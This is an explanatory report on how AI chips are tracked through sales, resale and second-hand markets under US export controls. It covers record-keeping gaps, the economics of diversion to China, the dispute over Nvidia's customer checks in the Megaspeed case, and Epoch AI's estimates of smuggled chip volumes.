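# Tracking Resold AI Chips: Purchase Reporting, Foreign Resellers and Second-Hand Markets

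## Who makes, sells and buys AI chips, and who records each sale?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running artificial-intelligence models. Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, is the largest seller. It released the H100 in 2022, and analysts still express a mixed stock of chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. AMD sells competing chips, and Google and Amazon design their own. Most customers buy servers, which commonly hold eight accelerators each, or whole racks rather than bare chips. The Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia reported as shipping in November 2026, puts 72 accelerators in one rack.

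Governments want to know where AI chips are because advanced AI takes a great deal of computing power, and chips, unlike software, have to be physically shipped. States also want to keep a lead in access to the most powerful chips, according to C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit trade through public records. The United States is mostly worried about China. Its stated aims include slowing China's progress in advanced chips and AI computing and keeping commercial technology out of China's military, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Such restrictions can fail unnoticed if nobody can tell whether a server sold to a firm in one country is still there. The research group Epoch AI counted unproven allegations of diverted or missing chips totaling almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, a quarter of the estimated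 computing power that China had legally imported or produced at home. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that any future international agreement on AI would also need a way to check who holds which chips.

### From the designer to the data centre

Nvidia designs chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates them, mostly in Taiwan. The chips are packaged with high-speed memory, and the finished accelerators go to server builders. Avellar and Grunewald name Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE among these builders. The builder mounts the accelerators in a chassis with ordinary processors, networking, power and cooling, and sells the machine under its own brand.

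Suppose an engineering firm in Malaysia wants one such server. It asks a local reseller, a firm that buys equipment and sells it on. The reseller orders from a distributor, a much larger intermediary that handles stock and logistics and sells mostly to resellers. The distributor bought the server from its builder, which bought the chips from Nvidia. By the time the server is running in Malaysia, four companies have sold it or the chips inside it. Each has an invoice naming its own customer, but none automatically learns of sales further down the chain.

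The AI chip supply chain has only a few major distributors (Avellar and Grunewald list TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics) but many smaller resellers around the world.

The largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, negotiate very large orders directly with Nvidia and put the hardware in data centres they run. These sales are relatively easy to track because the buyer normally operates the chips itself and is a well-known company with a legal department.

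Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of the annual report it filed in February 2026, defines direct customers as those who buy from Nvidia itself, including distributors, server manufacturers and cloud companies. Indirect customers buy through a direct customer, and they also include cloud companies. For example, a cloud company may have a contract manufacturer in Taiwan build its servers, in which case the manufacturer buys the chips. Customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $42.3 billion of Nvidia's $215.9 billion revenue in the year to January 2026. Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from those customers traced to end customers in the United States and Europe.

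### How much goes through each channel

Nvidia's published accounts split revenue by type of customer, which is related to sales channel, but they do not split it by channel. The table combines Nvidia's published 2025 figures with 2026 figures from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's latest quarterly filing.

| Type of customer | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to October 2026 |
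|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | $35.1bn (62%) | $60.1bn (52%) |
| AI clouds, industrial and enterprise | $16.1bn (28%) | $47.5bn (41%) |
| Edge computing | $5.8bn (10%) | $8.2bn (7%) |

Nvidia uses "hyperscale" to mean the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. Hyperscale revenue is the closest available proxy for direct sales, so about half of Nvidia's revenue in late 2026 probably came from buyers too big to need a reseller. The middle row includes specialised AI cloud firms, some of which deal with Nvidia directly, and businesses and institutions that buy from server builders, distributors and resellers. The share of the middle row's 41% that passes through a distributor or reseller is not public, so any precise figure for it is suspect. The edge row covers PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots and cars, which are mostly irrelevant here.

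Revenue from the mixed group in the middle row nearly tripled in a year, while hyperscale revenue grew by about 70%. If distributors and resellers kept their share of the mixed group, sales that pass through the most companies have been growing faster than hyperscale sales, which pass through the fewest.

A few direct customers account for much of Nvidia's revenue. Two supplied 22% and 14% of it in the year to January 2026. *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the shares of the top three at 16%, 15% and 13% for the first half of the following financial year. Nvidia did not name the largest, and a direct customer may be a manufacturer building for someone else. Still, an official who could question those three companies would learn the first buyer for 44% of Nvidia's revenue in that half-year.

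Nvidia's accounts don't show where its chips are, because the company reports revenue by the country of the customer's headquarters. It warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere.

### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, controls trade in "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A licence is the agency's permission for a particular transaction, and BIS can refuse it or attach conditions. Much trade in controlled goods needs no licence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), whether a transaction needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

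An item is identified by its code on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of controlled goods, and the code for the most powerful AI chips is 3A090. The destination matters most for China and the other countries under US arms embargo, which the EAR put together in Country Group D:5. The buyer matters if it is on the Entity List, where BIS names foreign companies and people whose purchases need a licence because of what they do or might do. Licensing policy towards China has moved back and forth. The Congressional Research Service records that BIS approved sales there of Nvidia's H20, a weakened H100, in August 2025, but in November 2026 Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China in its forecast for the following quarter.

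US law classifies a chip's movements by where they start and whether they cross a border. The Malaysian server can illustrate each type.

- If a server builder in California ships it to the firm in Malaysia, that is an **export**.
- If the firm later sends it to a sister company in Thailand, that is a **reexport**. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defined the term as an "actual shipment or transmission" of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, and the current wording keeps that core.
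- If the firm instead sells it to another company in Kuala Lumpur, that is an **in-country transfer**. The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Transfer (in-country)* is "a change in end use or end user" within the same foreign country.

An in-country transfer can fall under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) even if the server moves only a short distance or stays where it is. Customs officers have no reason to notice the sale, because the server doesn't cross a border. The EAR also cover many chips that never enter the United States, because the foreign direct product rule extends the regulations to certain goods made abroad with US technology.

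### Total processing performance

Regulators need a way to say which chips are powerful enough to control. The first attempt, in October 2022, ran into trouble. After BIS restricted the A100 and H100, Nvidia made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with the speed of the link between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 BIS closed that gap, in part by basing the control on a chip's arithmetic capacity, its total processing performance (TPP), and on how densely the chip packs it. The formula is

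TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

"MacTOPS" is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each of these operations is a multiplication followed by an addition, a step that neural networks repeat over and over. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count this step as two operations. Multiplying the trillions of operations per second advertised on a data sheet by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles, therefore gives the same result. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

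There is one trap. Nvidia's data sheet for the standard server version of the H100 advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but that assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some zeros. The EAR count the rate without the shortcut, which is half as high:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The 8-bit figure gives the same answer (1,979 × 8), because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. Without sparsity, Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that preceded Vera Rubin, has a published rate of about 2,250 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 4,500 trillion at 8 bits. Both give a TPP of about 36,000, so one B200 equals roughly 2.3 H100s by this measure.

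Both are far above the line. According to the law firm Cleary, a chip falls into the top category of controlled chips if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test covers smaller chips that a buyer could use in larger numbers.

TPP can also be summed across chips. According to the text of the EAR that CustomsMobile carried in August 2026, an applicant for a licence to ship AI chips must state the total TPP of the consignment, which is about 127,000 for one eight-chip H100 server. But TPP leaves out memory speed and the links between chips, which both matter a good deal in practice. For example, Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic capacity to fit the 2023 limits but kept its fast memory, which makes the chip well suited to running finished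 models.

### Who holds the records

A server leaves a fair amount of paper behind it. Most of that paper sits with private companies.

| Record | Who holds it | Does BIS see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Orders, contracts and invoices | Each seller, for its own customers | On request or in an investigation |
| Warranty and repair records | Chip designer, server builder or seller | On request or in an investigation |
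| Export filing | US government | Yes |
| Licence application | BIS | Yes, where the sale needs a licence |
| Air waybill or bill of lading, carrier tracking | Carrier, shipper and recipient | On request or in an investigation |
| Import customs entry | Customs authority of the importing country | For foreign imports, only if that government shares it |
| Data-centre inventory | Owner or operator | Rarely; some approved data centres must report |

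The export filing is the closest thing to a general record. Before a shipment leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder enters the details in the government's Automated Export System and receives a transaction number as proof. BIS, the Census Bureau and US Customs and Border Protection can consult these entries, as Avellar and Grunewald explain, but the public cannot. A server assembled in Taiwan and flown straight to Malaysia produces no such filing because it does not leave the United States, although the EAR may well apply to it.

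Licence applications are more informative because they give quantities and the intended end user, but they exist only for transactions that require a licence. BIS also has the authority to inspect commercial paperwork, from purchase orders to warehouse receiving reports, but Avellar and Grunewald found it unclear how systematically it does so. The agency has been short of money for years, and they describe its technology as outdated.

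Warranty records deserve more attention. When an owner sends in a failed part, the repair record links its serial number to a customer and an address, possibly years after the sale. But nobody has to make a warranty claim, and a holder with something to hide has a good reason not to.

Customs entries in the importing country can help outsiders as well as officials trace chips. C4ADS combined trade data from Southeast Asia with Chinese government records and corporate data to identify likely routes by which restricted Nvidia chips reached China. However, customs categories are broad, so the same code can cover both AI servers and ordinary ones.

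The remaining record in the table is the inventory, an operator's list of the serial numbers of the machines in its racks. It is the only one meant to show what is in a building today. Export filings and licence applications add up what somebody once shipped there, and they stay the same when the owner resells a server. But the general record-keeping rules in the EAR do not cover inventory logs. BIS requires them only from "validated end users", data centres that it has approved in advance to receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. These data centres must also report to BIS twice a year.

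## Why do chips drop out of the record when they are sold on?

Export law regulates transactions. Before each sale or shipment, the seller has to work out whether it needs a licence, and most of its duties end once it has delivered the goods and filed the paperwork. The AI server may run for another five years, during which its owner may sell it, pass it to a sister company or lose it to a creditor. Each of these is a new transaction, and the new seller has to work out for itself whether it needs a licence. If it doesn't need one, or needs one and doesn't apply, BIS receives nothing and its files still show the first buyer.

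Even the record of a chip's first sale can give the wrong location. Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers in Singapore, but a senior Singaporean official said in February 2025 that shipments to the country made up less than 1% of the company's revenue, Fortune (2025) reported. Multinational companies often order through a regional office and take delivery elsewhere, so the difference is not in itself evidence of smuggling. But an official working only from invoices would have wrongly concluded that about a fifth of Nvidia's output had gone to Singapore.

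### How chips change hands after the first sale

| Onward movement | Record it normally leaves | Who normally sees the record | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus sale by a large buyer | Invoice, disposal certificate, closed entry in an asset register | Seller and its customer | Everything after the disposal |
| Sale through several resellers | One invoice per sale | The two parties to each sale | The link from first seller to last buyer |
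| Transfer between affiliates | Internal transfer note, or nothing | The corporate group | The new user, sometimes the new country |
| Sale inside the US before export | Domestic invoice, then an export filing | Seller and buyer; US government for the filing | The link from the domestic sale to the foreign user |
| Repossession or liquidation | Loan documents, court or insolvency file | Lender, court, buyer | Often the serial numbers |
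| Used trade | Test report, invoice | Broker or refurbisher, and buyer | The chip's earlier history |

Large buyers end up with surplus chips for ordinary reasons, such as a construction delay, a cancelled project or the release of a faster chip. If both the seller and its customer are in the United States, the EAR normally impose no requirements on the sale. Officials can trace the big cloud companies' chips most easily, so chips become harder to trace when these companies sell their surplus. A validated end user is a partial exception, because its regular reports to BIS should reveal a drop in its stock, though not necessarily where the chips went.

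When a chip passes through several resellers, the sales records exist but are split among the companies. If four companies in turn resell a server, an investigator needs four sets of records, perhaps under four legal systems, and every invoice has to identify the same machine. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracing every chip through all its sales would not be feasible, and they propose document checks only for direct sales. They rate even those checks as low in effectiveness, because people can forge documents and companies can conceal who owns them.

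Resold chips sometimes reappear in Chinese procurement records. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* examined procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted US-designed chips. Regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the sales, and the chips were often part of large orders covering many products and suppliers. In one contract, a state telecommunications institute obtained four A100s for a "communications management platform".

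The United States has restricted the A100 since October 2022, but a contract from 2025 does not show when the chip reached China. It could have arrived lawfully before the restriction and had several owners since, or someone could have smuggled it into China a month before the contract. The two A800s in a Shanghai university's tender could also have arrived either way, because Nvidia designed that model for China and sold it there lawfully until late 2023.

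Affiliates don't always think of moving equipment among themselves as a sale, but under the EAR it is still a reexport or an in-country transfer. A group's published accounts cancel out sales between its members, so outsiders can't see them there. The sale of a company is harder to follow than the sale of a server. If a Chinese firm buys the shares of a Malaysian data-centre operator, the machines stay in the same racks and keep the same legal owner. Only the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, changes. This is recorded in a company register, where nobody looking for a chip shipment would start.

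A sale inside the United States usually needs no licence and no export filing. If the buyer then ships the chips abroad, it becomes the exporter, and the government's export system records whatever the buyer or its freight forwarder declares. According to The Wire China, federal investigators alleged that a Houston shell company bought thousands of Nvidia chips from Lenovo in such a domestic sale. The shell company's owner has pleaded guilty. The export filing can also look normal. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles case in which shipments left with labels for Malaysia or Singapore when neither destination required a licence.

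The Commerce Department narrowed that gap on 16 November 2026, when it announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. More sales will now require a licence application, and the exemption depends heavily on where a buyer's headquarters really are.

Repossession now matters because lenders accept AI chips as collateral. CoreWeave, a US cloud company, borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips in 2023. If such a borrower defaults, the lender or an insolvency administrator sells the chips. An American lender has usually filed a public notice of its claim, but the notice can describe the collateral in general terms, without listing serial numbers. A court file may contain a proper inventory, but BIS would have to know about it and ask for it. The administrator's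 job is to get a good price for the creditors, and they may know little about export controls. There seems to be no public count of how many controlled chips lenders or administrators have sold this way.

### The lawful second-hand market

Selling a used AI chip is legal in the United States and most other countries, as long as the seller obtains any licence required for the buyer or destination. Data centres replace hardware when a newer machine does enough extra work for the same electricity and floor space. They often send the old server to an asset-disposal firm, which wipes the drives and sells the machine whole or in parts. Refurbishers test and repair accelerators and may fit them into another chassis. Brokers match buyers with sellers and may never handle the goods.

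Dismantling servers makes the chips harder to track. Each accelerator has its own serial number, but a sales invoice may list only the chassis number, which can't be used to trace the eight accelerators once somebody has put them into other machines.

Company accounts give a rough idea of how old hardware is when its owner retires it. Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five at the start of 2025, citing the pace of AI development, and Meta adopted five and a half years. These are accounting estimates, and a company can sell a machine sooner or keep it longer, but they suggest that many of the H100s installed in 2023 and 2024 will be retired between 2028 and 2030. Most H100s have therefore probably not reached the used market as of late 2026, and that market likely consists mostly of the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, and older models, with some newer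 chips from surplus stock and failed projects.

A chip does not age out of export control. The EAR set the line by total processing performance, and a six-year-old chip that still works has the same TPP as on the day it left the factory. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is

312 × 16 = 4,992

which is just above the 4,800 line for the top category. The V100, which preceded it, comes to 125 × 16 = 2,000, with a performance density of about 2.5, and fails both tests for that category. A dealer with a mixed pallet of retired servers can easily have chips on both sides of the line.

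The evidence on resale prices is poor. No government appears to publish the number, age or price of used AI chips sold. Online listings give asking prices, sometimes for untested cards, and the larger deals between operators and brokers are private. Commercial indices track the hourly rent of an H100. Lower rents should pull down resale prices, but estimating resale prices from rents requires assumptions about electricity costs, remaining life and warranty cover. Trade statistics are little help because the customs codes are broad. They mix AI servers with ordinary ones and generally don't separate used machines from new ones. Any figure for the size of this market, or for the share of sales that end in diversion, would be a guess.

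### Price differences that reward diversion

Export controls bar Chinese buyers from lawfully ordering a B200, so anyone who can deliver one can charge more than the going rate elsewhere. Greg Thomas, who runs a firm that monitors grey-market chip sales, calls this an artificial scarcity and says "the money is just too good" (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

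BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025) reported on a Financial Times investigation that found B200s widely available on a Chinese black market. The newspaper put the mid-2025 price of an eight-chip server there at about 50% above the American price, a premium that changes with supply and US licensing policy. The C4ADS contracts list 56 chips for about $1.7 million, or some $30,000 each, but they cover several models, so the average can't be used to calculate a premium.

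A rough calculation shows how much the premium matters. Suppose a reseller buys a server for $300,000 and sells it in China for $450,000, a gross gain of $150,000. The maximum civil penalty for a sale this large is twice the value of the transaction, here $900,000. (BIS went that far in February 2026, when it fined Applied Materials $252 million over $126 million of chipmaking equipment.) If the premium is *m*, the chance of paying the penalty at which the expected gain falls to zero is

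p = m / 2(1 + m)

That is about 17% with a premium of 50%, and under 5% with a premium of 10%. The calculation leaves out prison, forfeited goods and the cost of intermediaries, all of which make diversion less attractive. It also assumes that BIS can collect, though a shell company with no money may never pay.

Nvidia responds that diverted systems are a bad purchase because large systems are complex and it provides no service or support for diverted ones. This is more convincing for a liquid-cooled rack of 72 accelerators than for an eight-chip server, which a competent buyer could keep running with spare parts. The lack of support presumably lowers what Chinese buyers will pay, but if the 50% figure was right, selling diverted systems was still profitable in 2025.

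The premium goes to whoever sells the chips into China, who may be three or four sales away from Nvidia. Companies nearer the top of the chain get their normal price and some extra sales. They can benefit slightly from a diversion without being complicit in it, so the law has to define how much they are expected to find out.

### What a seller has to know

An exporter that ships a chip without a required licence can face a civil penalty even for an honest mistake, but criminal liability requires a wilful violation. The seller's liability for what a customer later does with the chip depends on its "knowledge". Under the EAR, knowledge of a circumstance includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence" as well as certainty. Officials can infer that awareness if the seller consciously disregarded what it knew or deliberately avoided finding out more.

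According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they have knowledge that the reseller intends to divert them. A foreign reseller is liable under the EAR for its own sale, though that liability may be hard to enforce.

In practice the standard works through "red flags", warning signs that oblige a seller to ask questions. BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, which forms part of the EAR, gives examples:

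- The customer is reluctant to discuss the end use.
- The product doesn't fit the customer's line of business.
- The customer has little or no business background.
- The customer offers cash for a very expensive item.
- The customer declines routine installation, training or maintenance.
- The delivery address belongs to a freight forwarder.

In May 2025 BIS added guidance specific to AI chips. One of its warning signs is a data centre that can't confirm it has the power and cooling to run the equipment.

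A seller that notices a red flag must ask about it and weigh the answer. If the concern remains, the seller should either hold off on the sale or raise the matter with BIS. It also may not "self-blind", the guidance's term for cutting off information that would normally reach it. A sales manager who tells staff to keep customers from mentioning the end use breaks this rule, and not knowing the end use does not protect the company.

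If there is no red flag, though, the general guidance lets a seller rely on what its customer says. C4ADS describes the BIS rules as requiring exporters to trace end users down the supply chain. The general guidance does not go that far, although particular licences and rules can. A server builder filling an ordinary order for a well-known distributor has little reason to suspect anything, and the suspicious customer may appear three sales later. The company best placed to notice that customer is often a small reseller, which stands to earn the premium if the sale goes ahead.

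The red flags also work less well for used equipment. Many honest brokers are small, have short histories and use freight forwarders, and buyers of second-hand servers rarely want the maker to install them. These signs would stand out in a sale of new racks but are common in used sales, so a dealer who followed up on each one would be investigating a large part of the trade.

Seller checks stop some orders. According to Gerut, prosecutors allege that three men tried in October 2023 to buy 750 servers for $170 million with false end-user papers, and that one company's compliance controls blocked the purchase. The group allegedly then tried to order another 500 servers, but that deal also failed. However, a buyer refused by one seller can approach another, and the general rules create no shared list of refused customers.

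BIS can settle the question of knowledge for a particular customer by putting the customer on the Entity List or by sending the seller an "is informed" letter, a formal notice that shipments to that customer need a licence. Red flags alone can be enough to make a seller liable without either step, and this became the central issue in the argument over Nvidia.

### The dispute over Nvidia's customer checks

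Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men connected with the server builder Super Micro over alleged smuggling to China. Days later Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate whether Huang's remarks had misled officials who granted Nvidia licences, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

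Warren followed up in June with a letter questioning Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and the head of the board's audit committee, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2026). The letter cited an allegation by Culper Research that China still drove more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 financial year. Culper is a short-seller that profits if Nvidia's shares fall, and its figure combines illegal diversion with possibly lawful sales through Southeast Asian intermediaries.

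Nvidia had meanwhile tightened its checks, according to the Financial Times. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* summarises the newspaper's report that a new "whitelist" cut the number of authorised customers by more than half, after Nvidia sent inspectors and telephoned customers to check whether their businesses were genuine.

The argument came to a head over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US officials suspect it of helping to divert chips to China. They also suspect Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, of ties to Chinese intelligence. She and Jensen Huang, who are not related, had a relationship. He denies giving her confidential information and says he did not believe she was a spy.

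Two House committees questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, under oath on 1 December 2026. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he did not know or recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries, or what checks Nvidia had made on it. He said Teter was responsible for export compliance and customer checks. The committee's Republican majority wrote the summary. A chief executive's memory is also fairly weak evidence about a company's checks, and Nvidia's file on Megaspeed would be much better.

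Teter was interviewed the next day. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that he ordered a block on sales to Megaspeed in October 2025, and that Nvidia has also blocked companies associated with Alice Huang's network. But he indicated that Nvidia may not have told the server builders that supply customers in Southeast Asia about the blocks. If so, a blocked company could still have bought Nvidia chips from a server builder that didn't know it was blocked.

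Teter also indicated that in 2025 he might not have seen a failure to confirm the location of up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. There can be innocent explanations in a large fleet, such as cards away for repair. Still, 50 is nearly as many as the 56 restricted chips that C4ADS found in half a year of Chinese contracts, and 50 B200s would equal about 115 H100s by TPP. When asked about reports that two Chinese firms that had been proposed as facilitators for H200 sales might be smuggling fronts, he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. It matters under the EAR because a change of end user inside China is an in-country transfer.

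Nvidia's main defence is that the government never formally warned it. Its spokesperson said that when Nvidia voluntarily blocked Megaspeed in June 2025, Megaspeed was neither on the Entity List nor the subject of an "is informed" letter (Gioino, 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*). That is four months before the date Teter gave. Both dates may be right if, for instance, the first block was incomplete. The timing matters because Commerce investigators had already asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May. That request was not an official warning, but it would make any later sale to Megaspeed harder to defend.

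Part of the criticism has since shifted to the Commerce Department. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury and three other departments or agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but that "Commerce has the pen." Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked why the administration had not told Nvidia about its concerns. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, has demanded a list of every "is informed" letter sent since January 2025, which should show what formal notices BIS gave.

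Huang went further in the Senate on 3 December than he had before. He told senators that, "regretfully", he believed people were smuggling computers that contain Nvidia chips, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), *Jensen Huang hearing*. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China or planning to. That answers only part of the legal test, which also covers a seller who was aware of a high probability that the chips would be sent on, or who avoided finding out.

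The chairmen of the two House committees released the full transcript on 4 December and accused Huang of "a willful blindness to his role in our national security" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). They were describing his general attitude, though the phrase sounds like the EAR's ban on avoiding facts. A congressional committee can't rule that a company broke the EAR. To prove a violation, BIS or a prosecutor would have to show what Nvidia knew, or avoided knowing, about a particular customer at the time of a particular sale.

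Nvidia has also changed how it oversees compliance. As late as May 2026 it told shareholders that it had no chief compliance officer, though a board committee oversaw trade compliance, as Estrada (2026) notes in *Nvidia's interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance*. In November it set up a separate board committee for national security and export controls, which will meet at least quarterly. On 30 November it announced a chief compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board. Under an earlier plan, the officer would have reported through a committee.

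Critics object to Nvidia's new compliance chief reporting to CEO Huang. In AsiaOne's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026), a Reuters story, the governance adviser Adrian Balfour says it is normal for a compliance officer to have two reporting lines. He says it matters more who can hire and fire the officer and set their pay. John Busenbark, a management professor at Notre Dame, expects the post to be "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive". Nvidia is still considering candidates, so neither view has been tested.

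The more practical change may be Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's software for verifying where a chip is and that it is genuine. Nvidia says that the software tracks more than 100,000 chips and that cloud companies outside the United States must use it if they rent out Nvidia chips. Unlike an invoice, this would give Nvidia information about some chips long after the sale. Nvidia announced the requirement for cloud companies and did not mention ordinary businesses that buy one server from a reseller and sell it three years later.

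## How many chips have been diverted, and what do the known cases show?

Every published total of diverted AI chips is an estimate, because BIS's records mostly stop at the first export and people who move chips illegally don't report it. The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which covers chips and servers physically moved into China by the end of 2025. Its central figure is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

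Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. One method starts with chips that left the lawful supply chain, and the other starts with sellers of restricted chips inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both points, so the two methods should produce similar estimates.

### An estimate from reported cases

For the first method, the group built a database of diversion allegations from 2024 and 2025, using indictments and investigative journalism. It left out attempts it knew had failed. The entries add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost nine-tenths of that total comes from two cases, the servers that Super Micro sold to an intermediary (141,000) and the chips that seem to be missing from Megaspeed's data centres (111,000). The other ten entries range from about 10,000 H100s to six A100s in a case involving a college student.

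The group then discounted the total. It assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Super Micro servers went to China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did. It took off roughly another fifth because some allegations will turn out to be false or exaggerated. Finally it scaled the result up for diversion that nobody has noticed, on the assumption that known cases make up about 25% of the real volume. A rough version using the midpoints looks like this:

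(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

153,000 / 0.25 ≈ 612,000

Epoch AI ran a simulation that repeatedly drew a random value for each input. The median result was about 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. The group estimates that rate at 10% to 80%, though one of its notes has 10% to 60%. Dividing 153,000 by 80% and by 10% gives about 190,000 and 1.5 million, which covers nearly the whole interval. The 25% median draws on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), which are sensible comparisons but not measurements of chip smuggling.

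Applying one detection rate to cases of every size is probably the weakest step in the estimate. A 25% rate means three chips escaped notice for every one detected. Since two cases dominate the database, there would have to be about six more operations on their scale, or a very large number of small ones. A buyer of a billion dollars' worth of servers has to deal with Nvidia or a large server builder and will probably attract attention eventually. If so, the detection rate for very large cases is well above 25% and the estimate is too high.

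Delays in disclosure, by contrast, can make the database undercount diverted chips. BIS put a hold on shipments to Super Micro's intermediary long before the case became public. Some investigations into shipments from 2025 may still be secret, and the database would be missing those chips even though officials know about them.

### An estimate from sellers in China

Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so vendors can advertise and talk to reporters. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

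The second method multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor, which gives roughly 118,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumed that vendors and brokers handle about 82% of smuggled chips and that end users import the rest themselves, which brings the 2024 total to roughly 144,000.

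The ranges for 2025 are wider because fewer reports that year counted vendors, and because the United States blocked sales of the H20 from April to July, which sent buyers to the black market. One seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in those months. To account for sellers of that size, the group raised its upper estimate of a vendor's sales to 40,000 chips a year for the ban period.

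The vendor method gives a total of about 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The estimate is too high if vendors exaggerated their stock to reporters, or if brokers sold the same chips to one another and each counted the sale. It is too low if more big buyers than expected arranged their own imports, since reporters are much less likely to hear about those deals.

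To combine the methods, Epoch AI averaged the random draws from both simulations, giving the reported cases more weight. Both distributions have a long upper tail, so averaging raises the median, which is why the combined figure of 660,000 is fairly close to the vendor figure. Averaging also narrows the interval, but this is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. Five of the smaller cases are in both sets of evidence, and some of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale in China in 2025 may also be the ones in the Super Micro case, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

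### Smuggled chips and China's lawful supply

The unadjusted allegations equal about a quarter of China's estimated lawful supply, which implies a lawful supply of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would then make up about 19% of China's total at the bottom of the combined range, 35% at the median and 57% at the top. The evidence is consistent with smuggling being either a useful supplement for Chinese AI companies or their main source of chips.

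Counting in H100-equivalents may also make the smuggled share look too large by undervaluing legally imported H20s. Epoch AI compares chips by their arithmetic speed at 8 bits, without sparsity. By that measure, the almost $18 billion of H20s that China imported before the April 2025 ban equal only about 220,000 H100s. The H20's fast memory makes it more useful for running trained models than this measure suggests.

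None of these figures include chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, which US rules generally allow. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's estimate of one third excludes remotely accessed chips, so the difference does not mean that smuggling has grown.

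### Earlier estimates

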